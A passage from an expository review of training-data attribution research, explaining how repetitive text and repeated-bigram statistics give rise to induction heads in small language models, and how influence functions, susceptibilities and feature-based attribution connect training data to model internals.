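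The retraining results support that conclusion well. Two other observations in its favor are less informative. Influential samples were spread evenly throughout the period, as one would expect of well-shuffled data. The positive influences also outweighed the negative ones. At an exact minimum, the influences of all training samples sum to zero because their gradients cancel, as in the peanut example (80 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.8). A positive total may therefore mean only that training was still strengthening the head.

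Interventions on text selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened others. In the largest of the four models, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. The same interventions changed how much the models benefited from a long context, which the team regards as causal evidence that induction heads support this ability. But repetitive text could also have taught the models this ability through other components, and the team acknowledges possible confounders.

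### Repetitive text

The sequences that most influence induction heads are often non-prose text, including XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. The top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total influence.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the structure of this text matters rather than its content. They had a language model describe patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model. It found about 900 patterns and wrote programs that generated new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the test period in all four models, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Text generated from patterns in the largest model's own influential samples raised that model's score less, to 0.521.

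This is some of the study's best evidence that a statistical property, rather than a set of documents, strengthens the heads, because the generated text shares little with the original samples except their patterns of repetition. Natural samples did better than generated ones only when the team added 100,000 of them, perhaps because the generated text had become too uniform.

For OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, the evidence is only qualitative. The team scored training text for induction heads, and the top samples included alphabetical word lists, months followed by numbers, and lists of near-identical search phrases. The repetition seems more abstract than in the small models. Scoring text for the larger model took 384 hours of processor time, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia model. Retraining it would have required far too much computation, so it is unknown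 whether removing the top samples would affect the heads.

### Setting the statistic directly

Another approach is to choose a statistic, build training text that has it, and see which components form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did this with two statistics of repeated bigrams, frequency and reliability. Suppose a sequence contains "Bell Labs" and later "Bell" again. Frequency is the share of tokens that, like the second "Bell", have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before, in this case "Labs".

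They generated text from the bigram statistics of a web corpus, adjusted it to have a chosen frequency and reliability, and trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters on it. They repeated this for 60 combinations. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough, and reliability mattered more:

| Frequency | Reliability | Tokens that complete a repeated pair | Induction heads |
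|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% | Formed |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | Did not form |

The two corpora contain the same number of repeated bigrams, so counting repetitions could not have predicted the outcome. The results probably differ because, with a reliability of 0.1, copying the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) similarly explains that text generated from bigram probabilities alone often doesn't lead to induction heads because it contains few consistent repetitions.

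Aoyama and colleagues fitted a curve for the boundary between success and failure:

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, this gives a required reliability of about 0.37. If only 1% of tokens offer a chance to copy, the required value rises to about 0.89. (The curve marks where the predicted score for the best induction head reaches 0.5, so weaker heads can form slightly below it.)

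Other properties of the text also affected whether induction heads formed. When each token was independent of the one before, the main measure showed no induction heads, even with frequency and reliability at 0.9, though other measures showed some copying. The distribution of unigram frequencies mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and tokens also fell into categories whose members had similar successors.

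Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of natural web text passages that contained a repeated bigram. More repetition produced stronger heads but had no clear effect on when they appeared. The timing depended on the number of sequences per training step and the length of each sequence, not on model size between 50 million and seven billion parameters. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, the formation period ended earlier in larger models, at about step 2,000 for 14 million parameters and step 800 for 160 million. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one recorded when heads began to form and the other when they became strong.

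These experiments give clearer causal evidence about a statistic than removing documents does, because the experimenter sets the statistic and trains a new model for each value. They are less realistic, though, because text generated from bigram probabilities has no topics, facts or sentences, and a two-layer model has few other ways to use a repetition.

### Small shifts in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate how a component would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards program code. They call this response a susceptibility. To estimate it without retraining, they make many small random changes to a head's weights, favouring those that barely raise the loss. For each altered version they record two numbers, the rise in overall loss, $\phi$, and the difference between the loss on the shifted data and the loss on the original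 data, $\Delta L$. The susceptibility is

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$$

Researchers can also compute the susceptibility for a single token in its context. If the value is negative after subtracting the head's average, changes that damage the head's general performance also make this token harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction. If $\phi$ is the loss on a test sample and the shift consists of extra weight on one training sample, the susceptibility becomes a form of influence closely related to ordinary influence functions.

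Baker and colleagues computed these values for the 16 heads of a three-million-parameter model without feed-forward layers and looked for common patterns. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for every head and distinguished the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. It accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation in the two layers, but it appeared in all four training runs the team examined.

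The text associated with this pattern consisted largely of repeated token pairs that are rare in the corpus. A pair counted as rare if the second token followed the first no more than 5% of the time. Measuring this bigram frequency helps distinguish between copying from the prompt and completing a pair the model has memorised.

A susceptibility describes how a trained model would respond to a change, not what made the model the way it is. In an earlier study of the same kind of model, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that one of the model's two induction heads mattered more than the other for predicting code. Removing this head particularly hurt the prediction of repeated punctuation and special characters. They suggest that code may have strongly influenced the head during training.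 The XML and program code in the Pythia results suggest a similar influence, but neither study tested this by training a model without code.

*Patterning* (2026) inverts the susceptibilities to calculate which change in the training data should produce a desired change in the model, then trains a small language model on data reweighted for induction patterns. Giving these patterns more weight produced earlier and stronger induction heads, and suppressing them prevented the circuit from forming. In Pythia, removing the most influential documents only delayed the circuit. The models and methods differ, but this contrast would be expected if the circuit depends on a statistic that many documents share. The remaining documents could then compensate for the removed ones, unless training suppressed the pattern in all of them.

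### A document and a statistic

A document's influence can be very different from the influence of a statistic it contributes to. A single page adds to thousands of counts at once, including unigram frequencies, bigrams and the co-occurrence of every pair of names on it, and its influence score combines all these effects. A statistic such as the co-occurrence of Bell Labs and Google draws on thousands of documents, each of which might have a negligible score.

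Adding up those scores would be a start, but the peanut example shows that such sums can be very inaccurate when the group is large. The sum would also include the effects of everything else in the documents. Retraining without the documents would have the same weakness as Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, since it would remove statements of ownership too. A better test would edit the documents so that one statistic changes and the others stay nearly the same, for example by replacing "Google" with the name of a company that is mentioned about as often.

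Deleting some text from the corpus can also change the effect of the text that stays. Barez and colleagues describe work in which deleting some people's personal information led a model to memorise more of what remained, because memorisation of one sequence depends on similar sequences elsewhere. The remaining text can also preserve what an experimenter meant to remove. For example, the calendar order of the months survived after their co-occurrences were deleted.

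The effect of a document also depends on when it appears in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a simple network to match living things with their properties. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. A dog example helped it learn about sparrows in the first stage, because both are animals, but hindered it in the second, when the network had to separate the two.

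Lee and colleagues confirmed this by retraining without individual examples. When they removed examples for only short periods, the loss changed most at the stage where the estimated influence was greatest. In language models, the influence between tokens such as brackets or repeated pairs also changed suddenly at known stages of training. An influence score from one checkpoint may therefore have the wrong sign for another. This is a bigger problem for attempts to explain a finished model from its final weights than for Chen and colleagues' retraining, which targeted the period when each head formed.

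### Joining data attribution to the model's internals

A common objection to data attribution is that it leaves out what the model computes. An ordinary influence function uses the gradients of all the weights but reduces them to one number per document. If a news article had a high influence on the answer "Google", we couldn't tell from that number whether the article had strengthened a link with Bell Labs, made "Google" more likely everywhere, or changed where a head attends. For this reason, Barez and colleagues don't generally count data attribution as a mechanistic method.

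They do see it as complementary, and they describe recent work that connects the two. One method they cite, Concept Influence, replaces the test loss with a concept inside the model, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* makes a similar substitution for heads and also tries it on sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. For a feature that responds to mathematical notation, the top training samples contained LaTeX formulas. This result is encouraging, but the paper does not test it by retraining the model.

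Attribution of this kind requires a component whose function the researcher can already measure. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to relax this requirement for refusals of harmful requests by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fit a linear formula that uses 75 sparse-autoencoder features to predict how likely the model is to refuse. They then estimate how one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula's coefficients, either by changing the features or the tendency to refuse.

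The formula describes the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The scores may still be useful, since leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The study concerns fine-tuning examples and includes no corpus statistics.

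The objection therefore applies to ordinary influence functions but not to all data attribution. The combined methods identify both a component and the text that strengthened it, and in small models retraining confirms the connection. Their explanations can be no better than the score used to describe the component. If a researcher scored Pythia-1.4B's "memory head" by how strongly it promotes place names, the method would probably return text about geography in general, which would explain little about why the model can name the capital of Poland.

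Induction heads are also easier to trace to training text than facts are. An induction head needs no particular pair of words in its weights, and a large share of the corpus can help train it. To trace GPT-J's mistake about Bell Labs, the score would have to measure how much a component favours "Google" over "Nokia" after this one name. Far fewer documents would affect that score, and the 14-million-parameter models that are small enough to retrain many times may never learn the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the value of attribution lies in explanation, and that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. None of these studies has yet provided such an explanation for facts.
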